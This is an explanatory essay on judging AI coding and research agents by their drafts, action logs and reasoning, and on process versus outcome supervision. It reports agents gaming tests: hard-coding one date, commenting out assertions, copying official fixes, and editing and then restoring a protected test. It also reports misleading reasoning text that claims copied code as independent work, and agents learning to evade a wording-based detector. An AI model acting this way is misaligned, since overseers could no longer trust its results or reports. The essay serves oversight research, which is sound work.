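# Judging an AI Agent by How It Revises Its Work

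## What a revision trajectory is and why overseers want to read it

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and responding to the results. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST), describe agents as using tools in a feedback loop of many turns to solve problems such as debugging software. A coding agent, for example, opens files, edits them, runs the tests and edits again. Work done this way goes through drafts, but an overseer, the person or organisation that has to decide whether to accept the work, often sees only the last one.

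Judging an agent by how it revises means reading the earlier drafts and the feedback as well as the final draft, to try to catch problems that the final draft doesn't show. The two that matter most here are shortcuts, where the agent satisfies the check without doing the task, and deceiving the overseer about what it did.

Judging an AI agent by how it revises its work is not an established method and has no name of its own, but it draws on several literatures. The closest work in software research is what *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) calls trajectory-aware evaluation, the study of how coding agents search, call tools and recover from errors on the way to an answer. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) proposes procedure-aware evaluation, aimed at "corrupt success", where an agent reaches the correct end state by breaking mandatory rules. In education research, *Agentivism*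 (2026), a theory of learning with AI, holds that a student's finished work is weak evidence of learning once AI can help produce it, so graders need to look at things like revision patterns.

Schools are a fair comparison because they have already graded people on collections of work. In *Portfolio Assessment and Education Reform*, Stecher describes portfolios designed to gather drafts, revisions and final pieces, and Pittsburgh's writing portfolios were supposed to contain every draft of the chosen pieces. But the comparison is weak because students differ from AI agents and leave different records. A student typically selects three to seven pieces for the grader, while software can store every command an agent runs.

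### Drafts, action log and reasoning text

A revision trajectory is the ordered series of an agent's drafts, with the feedback received between them:

draft 1 → feedback 1 → draft 2 → feedback 2 → … → draft *n*

A draft is the whole work as it stands when feedback arrives, such as the code when the tests run or a report when a reader comments on it. The feedback can come from a test, a person or another model. The final output is draft *n* without its history.

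In an example from *Seq@K* (2026), which gives models repeated feedback on their attempts, a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback on the first attempt was that the model should have declined this off-topic question. Every later attempt still answered it, but the model changed the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. All five attempts failed the same criterion. An overseer could tell from the fifth attempt alone that the answer was wrong, but would need the whole series to see that the model kept changing things nobody had criticised. Revision can also do harm, as *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found with research agents that disrupted existing content and citations while revising their reports.

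An overseer may have two records besides the drafts. The action log lists the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and edited, and the pages it fetched. The reasoning text, often called chain of thought, is what the model writes to itself while working, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. (Many AI researchers use "trajectory" more broadly than the definition above. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), it means the full sequence of reasoning and actions.) Reading all this by hand is slow, so overseers often give it to a monitor, which is a person, model or classifier that reads an agent's record and scores it for suspicion. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), it is now common to use a language model as the monitor and show it the actions,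 the chain of thought or both.

Each record of an agent's work misses something, so it matters which one the overseer has. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave agents software repairs in which a protected test contradicted the correct behaviour, so no honest fix could pass. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash received a forged message granting permission to change the test. The model edited the test, then restored it on the next turn. Comparing the first draft with the last would not have revealed the edit, because the final files were clean. Zhang caught it only because the experiment counted every write to a protected file.

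Reasoning text has a different weakness because it can omit or misrepresent what the agent did. AISI's monitor flagged cheating in cybersecurity tests by every model it analysed, but the models often had not reasoned about the cheating in their chain of thought. When asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes the reasoning text contradicts the rest of the record. Endor Labs, a security company, reports that an agent opened an installed copy of the library it was supposed to repair, then wrote that the copy confirmed an implementation it had "reasoned out independently". Its code matched the copy character for character, and the record contained no earlier draft or hypothesis for the copy to confirm. The missing draft alone would be weak evidence, since a model can work something out without writing it down. Together with the exact match and the logged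 file access, it makes the agent's account very hard to believe.

### Three runs that all pass

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a date parser, a function that turns written dates into a standard form. The parser reads "17 March 2026" correctly but fails on "7 March 2026", because its pattern for the day, `\d\d`, requires exactly two digits. The agent can run one test, which checks "7 March 2026". Whoever set up the task copied the code from a live project along with its change history, which includes the maintainers' later fix for this bug.

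Three runs of the agent start with the same wrong guess. In each run, draft 1 strips stray spaces from the input, the test still fails, and the error message is feedback 1. The runs differ after that.

- **Run A** repairs the parser. The agent reads the pattern, sees the problem and changes it to `\d\d?`, which accepts one digit or two.
- **Run B** adds a special case. If the input is exactly "7 March 2026", the function returns the expected answer. Everything else stays broken.
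- **Run C** finds the official fix in the project's history and copies it. The official fix happens to be the same added question mark.

| | Draft 2 | Visible test ("7 March 2026") | Hidden test ("8 March 2026") | Action log before draft 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | Corrected pattern | Pass | Pass | Opens and edits the parser |
| Run B | Special case for one date | Pass | Fail | Opens and edits the parser |
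| Run C | Corrected pattern, identical to A | Pass | Pass | Searches the history, opens the official fix |

A visible test is one the agent can see or run, and a hidden test is one kept from it. A careful reader will find Run B's shortcut in the final code, and a hidden test on any other single-digit day will also expose it. Run C's final code is the same as Run A's, so neither reading the code nor testing it can distinguish them. Their first and second drafts are also the same, which is a problem for judging an agent by how it revises. Only the action log or a candid line in the reasoning text can show the difference, so an overseer who keeps only the drafts will miss it.

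NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes real runs like these, which CAISI found by searching its old logs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real past bugs in open-source software. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks the way Run B does or by removing checks. In one of them, an assertion (a built-in check) failed when keys and values overlapped, and the model commented it out. OpenAI's o3 did something close to Run C, downloading a newer version of the library to see how somebody else had fixed the bug. Anthropic's Opus 4 looked at some later changes to the code, but CAISI found no case in which it viewed the official fix for the bug it was working on, so searching the history doesn't by itself make a run like Run C.

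The loophole is an ordinary by-product of building tasks from real bugs. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found it in the public version of another benchmark, SWE-Bench-Pro, where standard commands for browsing a project's history can recover the intended fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain counted 63% of one model's successful fixes on that benchmark as retrieved. Keeping a record of an agent's work is useful even if nobody plans to read it. NIST points out that because the SWE-bench project had stored the logs of past submissions, outsiders could assess the damage after someone discovered the loophole.

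### What counts as a shortcut, and what counts as deception

A shortcut is a way to satisfy the check without doing the intended task. AI researchers also call it reward hacking, especially when it arises in training. Run B clearly takes a shortcut, but whether Run C does depends on what the task was for.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a near-perfect example of Run C. The bug description hinted that an old problem had come back, so the agent looked up the earlier fix, followed it almost line for line, and openly referred to the previous fix pattern in its final message. The paper considers this a reasonable strategy that a human developer would also use, and faults the benchmark for supplying the answer with the task. That seems right for an overseer who wants a working parser, but Run C doesn't show whether the agent can repair parsers,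 and an overseer who wants to know that is likely to draw the wrong conclusion from the pass.

Definitions of cheating differ on this point. Hamin and Edelman define it by the evaluation's purpose, as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the task is built. In their terms, Run B is grader gaming and Run C is solution contamination. NIST's *Background* to the same work adds that what counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. AISI's definition depends on the task's scope and rules, so Run C would be cheating under it only if the project's history was out of bounds. An overseer who never said whether the agent may read the history will have trouble calling Run C a violation, even if the resulting score is very misleading.

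Behaviour is deceptive only if it gives the overseer a false belief *because* that belief serves the agent's aim. None of the three runs is deceptive as described so far. If the agent in Run C also reported that it worked out the fix by studying the pattern, the overseer would believe something false, but we still wouldn't know why the agent wrote it.

Researchers disagree about how much an agent's reason for misleading someone should matter. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) leaves intention out and sets three conditions: the receiver of a signal acts in a way that benefits, or could benefit, the system that sent it; that action is reasonable given what the receiver believes; and that belief is inconsistent with the sender's own. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, offers a counterexample to judging by results alone. A system flips one coin to decide whether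 to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It will trade and conceal a quarter of the time, yet nothing in it chose concealment for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov wants evidence that the advantage of misleading someone contributed to the choice. The word "because" in the definition above adds the same requirement, which a single trajectory will rarely meet. The log of Run C proves that the agent copied the fix, but not why it said otherwise.

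### Two questions about the history

The case for reading the history rests on two questions, and a yes to one doesn't carry over to the other.

*Does the history add information to the final output?* Run C shows that it can. How much it adds in general is an empirical matter, and the fair test is against everything the overseer already knows for free. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, write the quantity as

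Δ(*S*) = *m*(*E* | *T*, *C*, *S*) − *m*(*E* | *T*, *C*)

where *T* is the result of the visible check, *C* the cost of the run, *S* a judge's score for the process, *E* a later consequence that neither agent nor judge could observe, and *m* a measure of how well the known things predict *E*. If the judge's score only repeats what the result and the cost already reveal, Δ is zero.

Their agents were small open models that wrote tests meant to catch real bugs in Python projects. A good test fails while the bug is present and passes after the fix. The agents could only watch their tests run on the buggy code. To determine *E*, the experimenters then ran each test against the real fix, repeated the run, and tried an unrelated change as a control. Across 1,255 trajectories, the visible result and the cost already predicted *E* with an AUC of 0.826. (AUC is the chance that a random good test ranks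 above a random bad one, and 0.5 is guessing.) Adding the score of a judge with 32 billion parameters raised the AUC by 0.050, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 0.081. The gains from four smaller judges were not clearly different from zero. Eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran tests, provided most of the large judge's gain without any judge. Adding the large judge's score to those counts raised the AUC by 0.020, and the stricter of two intervals for that figure includes zero.

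The average gain is small, but Runs A, B and C all pass, so a better comparison for them is the 722 tests that ran and failed on the buggy code, as a good test should. All 722 looked right from outside, but only 208 were good. Among these tests, the judge's score added 0.103 to the AUC over cost. Tests from trajectories in the upper half of the scores were good 42.0% of the time, against 17.2% in the lower half. The history helped most when the visible result was least informative, which is roughly what an overseer would hope for. However, the experiment measured the quality of tests and did not look for shortcuts, and 91% of the good tests came from two projects. The 32-billion-parameter judge is also weak by the standards of late 2026, so 0.050 should not be read as an upper limit on the gain.

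In the same experiment, Yan and colleagues also hid all the tool outputs, leaving only the agent's own account of its work. The large judge did about as well as before, so it may have been relying on that account, which is harmless only if the agent has no reason to embellish it.

Process-based supervision gives feedback that depends on the steps an agent takes, while outcome-based supervision looks only at the final output or its effects. Once agents are rewarded for a good-looking revision history, that history may become less informative. For example, an agent in Run C that had learned what overseers like to see could open the parser first, write a plausible failed draft or two, and only then bring in the copied fix.

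Some evidence already suggests that training can make a detector less effective. *HackTrace* (2026) describes training a coding agent with a penalty whenever a detector flagged a shortcut. A detector that relied on wording failed because the agent learned to evade it, while one that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while generating text, kept catching shortcuts. This is encouraging for activation monitoring, but it offers little reassurance to an overseer who has only the drafts, action log and reasoning text, since none of these contain activations.

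## Supervising the process and supervising the outcome

An overseer who reads an agent's drafts is relying on evidence about process. AI researchers have long disagreed about how much such evidence adds to a good check of the result, mostly with training in mind. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it, so somebody has to choose what the reward depends on. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) gives the formulas in their plainest form. Outcome supervision gives one reward, for the state in which the work ends:

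*R* = *r*(*s*ₖ)

Process supervision gives a reward at every step and adds them up:

*R* = *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … + *r*(*s*ₖ, *a*ₖ)

Here *k* is the number of steps, *s* is the situation the model faces at a step, and *a* is what it does there.

In the date-parser example, an outcome reward of 1 for passing the visible test gives Runs A, B and C the same score. A process reward that subtracts a point for opening the official fix puts Run C below Run A, even though their code is identical. The penalty only works if the overseer has ruled the fix off limits and has a log that shows the agent opening it. Grading the result more finely wouldn't separate Runs A and C, because they would pass the same checks. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes an outcome reward of this kind, equal to the share of checks that the work passes, which is more informative than pass or fail but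 would still give both runs the same score.

### The case for process and the case for outcomes

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation, compared AI with engineering to argue for supervising process. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to build AI systems the same way, by splitting a long task into short ones that make sense separately and supervising each. For instance, a system that reviews the evidence on iron supplements would find the papers, check each one's design and risk of bias, and then write a summary.

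They gave two reasons for supervising the process. First, some important tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over several decades, have outcomes that no one can measure in time. Second, where an outcome measure exists, a capable enough system will eventually game it if that is easier than doing the work, because the measure can't fully separate what seems good from what is good.

The point about unmeasurable tasks is hard to dispute, but the point about gaming is less decisive, because a model can also game the scores for its steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that checking answers with a program removes a learned judge that a model could fool, and that using a learned judge to score steps brings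 the problem back.

Outcome supervision also demands less of the overseer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of chip design, where power consumption and area measure the result, but judging the design process takes detailed expert knowledge. An overseer who doesn't understand a good step may well mark it down. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that training a system end to end can almost always improve its score on any single metric, and that end-to-end systems had outperformed structured ones in vision and language.

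Sometimes the outcome check is so good that the path hardly matters. Suppose a model settles a mathematical conjecture and writes its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every inference. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. After that, it makes no difference to the truth of the result whether the model got there by insight or after hundreds of bad drafts. (It would make a difference to someone who wanted to know whether the model had found the proof or copied it, which is the problem with Run C again.)

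The date parser's only visible test tries a single date, so it is a far less complete check than a proof checker. Uesato and colleagues make roughly this distinction, saying that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete evaluation and process feedback suits the rest. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends giving rewards at the finest level at which the feedback is trustworthy. That seems like the right rule, though much of the difficulty is in identifying that level.

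### Two experiments on maths problems

Uesato and colleagues ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison on a language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate worked solutions written by people. For outcome supervision, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on those that ended in the right number regardless of the working, and repeated the procedure.

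The researchers measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of *correctly answered* problems whose working contained at least one wrong step, as judged by human raters. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model trained to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer.

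| Training | How they chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process (worked solutions) | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome (right answers) | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process (worked solutions) | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Outcome (right answers) | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The answers were about equally good, but the reasoning was worse under outcome supervision. In one solution, the model had to calculate how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

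The trace error rates are rough estimates from 200 problems per model, so the direction of the difference between them is more believable than its size. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters have to agree on a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. The same range for the 11.4% is 4.8% to 18.0%.

A less expected finding was that the reward model's predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time but with the final-answer labels only 77%, even though the researchers had trained it only on whether final answers were right. It had apparently learned to check the steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be particular to maths, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In a coding task with a weak test, a bad step such as Run B's special case can be the easiest way to pass.

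Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to MATH, a much harder set of problems, and to models built on GPT-4. They trained two judges and compared how well each could pick a correct solution from many candidates, without using reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. The outcome judge learned from final answers. The process judge learned from human labels on about 800,000 individual steps in 75,000 solutions, and it scored a solution by multiplying together its estimates that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of about 0.82, and changing one of them to 0.1 lowers it to about 0.08.

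Each judge picked one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process judge picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, and the outcome judge did so 72.4% of the time. On recent maths and science exam questions, with 100 solutions per question, the figures were 72.9% and 63.8%.

The main comparison wasn't quite fair, because the judges learned from different solutions. The outcome judge had at least ten times as many, while the process judge's labellers mostly saw convincing solutions with wrong answers. So Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the large process judge stood in for the human labellers and every small judge learned from the same solutions. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues suggest that Uesato and colleagues found a tie on final answers because a small amount of step labelling does about as well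 as a large amount of outcome labelling.

Both experiments used models far weaker than those of 2026, and the advantage of step labels has turned out to be less general than it looked. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) had cautioned that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside maths. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), a process judge consistently beat an outcome judge on maths problems, but on science questions and coding the winner depended on the size of the model. The process judge had step labels only for maths, so the science and coding results tested whether its skill would transfer, and it mostly didn't.

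Researchers have also looked for cheaper labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes the change from human labellers to sampled continuations, where a model finishes the solution many times from a given step and the step's label depends on how often the model reaches the right answer. These labels are given to individual steps, but they don't supervise the process, because they measure whether a step leads to success and not whether it is legitimate. *LeanPRM* itself takes step labels from the Lean proof checker.

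Meanwhile, outcome rewards from automatic checks became a standard way to train reasoning models. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), their success revived interest in process rewards that would make the training more efficient. Process rewards still sometimes do better than outcome rewards in maths. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained small models on GSM8K and reached 63.7% correct answers with process rewards alone and 53.8% with outcome rewards alone. A mixture of one part process to nine parts outcome reached only 49.3%, which is hard to explain if process rewards simply add information.

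### Step rewards for agents

Agents take many more actions than a maths solution has lines, so a single reward at the end makes it hard to tell which actions helped. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in coding agents. The method goes back to a chosen step, tries alternative continuations from there, and rewards the original step by how much better its run ended than the alternatives did. With the same hardware and training time, an agent with 14 billion parameters trained this way solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, against 36.7% when trained with outcome rewards alone.

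That is a real gain, but it offers little reassurance to an overseer who worries about shortcuts, because the step rewards come entirely from final results. If opening the official fix makes Run C more likely to pass, the method will reward the agent for opening it.

Other developers use a judge's opinion of each step. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) sets the reward for a step to

*o* + (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ) / *m*

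where *o* is the outcome reward and the *r* terms are *m* separate judgements of that step, made after seeing what happened next. It reports that the added step scores helped on long tasks. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) also combines the two kinds of reward but finds the process score informative mainly on failed runs, where it can rank failures by how close they came. An overseer looking for hidden shortcuts has the opposite need, which is to tell successful runs apart.

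*Explore More, Drift Less* argues that outcome rewards can suffice for long interactive tasks, without step rewards, and offers a training protocol that addresses the causes of stalled learning one at a time. *RLVP* (2026) warns that most learned step rewards are fragile under heavy optimisation, and that naive per-turn rewards can make an agent worse. Its subtitle, "Penalize the Path, Reward the Outcome", describes a reasonable compromise for an overseer who can recognise some bad steps but can't say what a good path looks like.

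Some evidence also suggests that agents' results reveal less about their steps than maths answers do. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for their final verdict on a piece of work, then tested whether they had become better at finding its first error. On agent tasks, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, a smaller and more uneven gain than on maths. The paper's explanation is that agents often fail because they left something out, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively, so no single step is clearly wrong. A judge of revisions will probably have the same difficulty noticing a test that the agent never ran.

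### How much information a single total loses

The experiments leave open whether outcome rewards are worse in principle or whether developers have just used them badly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, treat this as a statistical problem. The same past runs can be recorded with the true reward for every step or with only the total reward for each run. Given only the totals, their method fits a step-reward function whose sums match them as closely as possible. It then fills in the missing step rewards with these estimates, so that any standard algorithm that needs step rewards can use the data.

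Their first theorem limits how wrong this can go. For any policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions,

|*Ĵ*(π) − *J*(π)| ≲ *k*^(3/2) · √(*C* · log(*M*/δ) / *N*)

where *J*(π) is the total reward that the policy really earns on average, *Ĵ*(π) is the same total under the estimated step rewards, *k* is the number of steps, *N* is the number of recorded runs, *M* is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. (The symbol ≲ leaves out a constant.) Four times as many runs halve the bound. A longer task makes it worse, but only by a power of *k* and not exponentially. Jia and colleagues conclude that, up to such factors, learning from outcomes is no harder statistically than learning from steps.

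The theorem's main assumption is coverage, the *C* in the formula. *C* is the largest factor by which π takes some action in some situation more often than the policy that produced the data. If π relies on an action that never appears in the data, *C* is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Surprisingly, coverage of single steps is enough. Suppose a task has 20 steps that don't affect one another, and at each step π takes a certain action twice as often as the policy that produced the data. The ratio is 2 for each step but 2²⁰, about a million, for the whole run, and earlier reasoning suggested that the amount of data needed for outcome supervision would grow with the whole-run ratio.

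The proof depends on different runs passing through the same situations. An estimate might overrate one step and underrate another so that the errors cancel in the total. But if many runs reach and leave the same situation by different routes, such errors will usually show up as wrong totals for some runs.

This condition is hard to meet with language models. When the situation includes everything the model has written so far, two runs that differ early can never reach the same situation later. Coverage of steps then amounts to coverage of whole runs, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that carries its full draft history forward is close to this case, so the reassuring version of the theorem may not apply to it.

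Later work has found harder limits. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves that no algorithm can avoid an extra factor of *k* when learning from totals. If a run counts as a success only when every stage succeeds, a learner may need on the order of 2ᵏ runs. A strict test suite is somewhat similar, because one broken part can fail the whole and the failure may not reveal which part broke. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies models that gather their own data as they learn. It gives an efficient algorithm for a broad class of problems, but also constructs a two-step problem in which outcome rewards require exponentially many attempts and step rewards don't.

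This mathematics doesn't cover gaming, because Jia and colleagues assume that the recorded total is the sum of the *true* step rewards, so anything the overseer would dislike about a step lowers the total. If the true reward for copying the official fix were −1, Run C's total would be lower than Run A's, and with enough runs, regression could trace the difference to the copying. But a visible test gives both runs a 1, so the totals contain no information about the copying, and more data won't separate the runs.

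### Rewarding foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns an undeserved reward through two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it maximises the sum of rewards, so an early action gets credit for the later rewards it makes possible. Rewarding individual steps as well doesn't remove the incentive, because those rewards go into the same sum.

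MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action *a* that maximises its reward now plus the rewards it can expect later. A MONA agent learns to choose the action that maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer gives approval without seeing how the action turned out. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only by way of plans that look sensible to the overseer.

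In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model solved Python problems in two steps. It first wrote test cases and earned a reward if they were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. It then wrote code and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also counted the reward for the code towards the choice of tests.

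With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set in which every answer is the same, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high measured reward but did poorly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on the good tests. The demonstration is clean but small-scale. The task had only two steps, and the researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

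MONA doesn't stop a shortcut that fits into one step. Farquhar and colleagues note that in this same task the model could hard-code the expected outputs when it writes the code, which is what Run B does. MONA also makes an agent depend on human foresight, so the agent would probably never learn a move like AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and meant it for far more capable ones.

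### Reading the path when the result is known

A judge of revision trajectories looks at steps, as in process supervision, but after the work is finished and usually with access to the final draft and its test results. MONA is designed to keep this hindsight out of the approval.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens when approval depends on outcomes. In another of their tasks, a model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. When a language model rated the summaries on their own merits, MONA prevented the model being trained from using nationality. When approval instead depended on the decision a fixed decision-maker reached from each summary, the model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. An overseer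 who only reads histories doesn't create this incentive, but one who also bases rewards on those readings might, if the readings depend on the outcome.

Even without any training, knowing the result may sway the judge. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) checked where in a solution automated step judges gave their lowest score. Four of them gave it to the final step in more than 40% of the solutions, which suggests that they were largely grading the answer. Two others did this much less, so the problem is avoidable. Human labellers can be swayed too. The people who labelled steps for Lightman and colleagues could see the correct final answer, which probably did little harm in maths, where a reader can check a line of algebra directly. Judging whether an agent had a good reason to search a project's history takes much more interpretation, and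 a passing test may well make the judge more generous.

An obvious remedy is to show the judge one draft at a time, ask for a score before revealing the next, and withhold the test results until the end. An overseer with enough resources should probably record those scores and then ask for a second judgment once the judge has seen how the run ended, because hindsight sometimes reveals a shortcut. When the agent in Run C opens the official fix, it could be looking for background, and the copying becomes clear only when draft 2 matches the fix.

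## Measuring how work changes after feedback

An overseer can compare each of an agent's drafts with the next by how much of the text changed, whether the meaning changed, or which requirements the new draft meets that the old one didn't. These measures often give different results. In the date-parser example, Run A fixes the bug by adding a single character. Renaming every variable in the file would have changed much more text without fixing the bug.

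### Changes in text and changes in meaning

Zhu, Wang and Searsmith (2025), in *Writing With Machines and Peers*, measured the amount of change in papers by ten graduate students. Each student wrote three drafts, with comments from an AI reviewer after the first and from classmates after the second. The researchers broke each draft into pairs of neighbouring words and calculated the Jaccard similarity of successive drafts:

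*J* = (word pairs found in both drafts) / (word pairs found in either draft)

Identical drafts score 1, and drafts with no pair in common score 0. Changing "the test passes now" to "the test fails now" leaves one shared pair out of five, so *J* is 0.2. The same edit in a 1,000-word report would leave *J* above 0.99, even though it reverses the finding.

The measure also can't show why a writer changed so little. One student barely revised after the AI review because, he said, he hadn't had time. He then rewrote most of the paper after his classmates' comments, with a similarity of only 0.20 between drafts. Another student's drafts stayed similar (0.90, then 0.84), but he had questioned the AI reviewer at length and given reasons for rejecting some of its suggestions.

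Researchers who study writing often separate cosmetic edits from substantial ones with a taxonomy that Faigley and Witte published in 1981. *Revision* (Guislain, 1988) reproduces it in a review of the field. Text changes add or remove information, and surface changes, such as corrected spelling, do neither. The distinction is useful but coarse, since new evidence and new reasoning for a claim both count as text changes. It carries over to code fairly well. Renaming a variable is a surface change, while Run A's corrected pattern and Run B's special case both count as text changes because they change what the program does, so the taxonomy doesn't distinguish a repair from a shortcut.

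### Requirements gained and lost

For work with a list of requirements, *Beyond Single-shot Writing* defines two rates that cover more of what an overseer cares about:

Incorporation rate = (requested changes that the next draft makes in full) / (all requested changes)

Break rate = (requirements met less well after the revision) / (requirements met at least partly before it)

Suppose draft 1 meets six of ten requirements and the feedback names two of the four it misses. Draft 2 meets those two but no longer meets one of the original six.

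- The incorporation rate is 2/2, or 100%.
- The break rate is 1/6, or about 17%.
- The total rises from 6 to 6 + 2 − 1 = 7.

If draft 2 had lost three of the original six, the incorporation rate would still be 100%, but the total would have fallen to five. The two rates also have different denominators, so a low break rate looks less harmful than it is. If a report already meets 20 requirements, an agent that makes one requested change but breaks 10% of those 20 leaves the report meeting only 19.

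Both rates depend on the list of requirements being complete. If the list contains only the date parser's one visible test, Runs A, B and C all have an incorporation rate of 100% and nothing that a revision could break. A high incorporation rate also doesn't prove that the agent used the feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) asked models to improve flawed answers with and without seeing the feedback. A large model made the needed correction 95.6% of the time with the feedback and 86.3% of the time without it. For a small model, the figures were 77.9% and 42.7%. The effect of the feedback is the difference between each model's two figures, which an overseer can't measure from a single trajectory.

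### How often agents ignore feedback or damage earlier work

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* applied these rates to five research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. A language model scored each report against criteria written for its question, and a simulated user sent feedback. The agents usually made more than 90% of the requested edits, but they also damaged 16–28% of the content they had already covered (each agent's break rate, averaged over three kinds of feedback). The average break rate was highest, at 31%, after requests for new or corrected content. It was still 21% after requests about formatting alone, such as adding bullet points.

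These rates probably overstate the loss somewhat. A criterion counts as broken if it falls from full to partial coverage, and a language-model judge won't always give the same text the same score. Because the break rate counts only falls, this inconsistency will mostly raise it. But some of the loss is real. Overall coverage usually fell too, and agents lost corrections they had made earlier. After its first revision, Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of the requests it had received. By the third, it satisfied only 66% of all the requests so far, although the earlier feedback was still in its input.

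Some of the damage depends on how developers set the agent up. When a separate language model with a search tool did the revising, the break rate for OpenAI's agent after content feedback fell from 29.6% to 10.7%.

The research agents ran on models that are now out of date, but newer models have similar trouble with code. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 61 software tasks. A simulated user added requirements in stages and reported failures, and automatic tests rechecked all the earlier requirements at each stage. Of the requirements that had worked and were tested again, 11.4% later failed. When an agent received a report that a stage had failed, it made the stage fully correct within two corrections only 15.4% of the time. Even when an agent repaired the failed requirement, some other stated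 requirement remained unmet 20.9% of the time.

The final score doesn't show which of these problems an agent has. Two DeepSeek models each completed 70.5% of the tasks, but one repaired about twice the share of failed stages, while the other was better at preserving requirements that already worked.

*Seq@K* sorted 842 revisions by how much of the feedback they addressed. 22% addressed none of it, 34% some and 44% all. Claude Opus 5.5 did the sorting, using instructions that the researchers developed from 14 examples they had found by hand, so the shares depend on its judgement. Some of the revisions that addressed all the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement that the work had previously met.

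The simplest way to ignore feedback is to resubmit the same work. In the coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts were identical to the previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Other revisions were cosmetic. For example, one model had to refuse a training request and give the user's gender as the reason. It reworded the refusal in each new attempt but never gave that reason.

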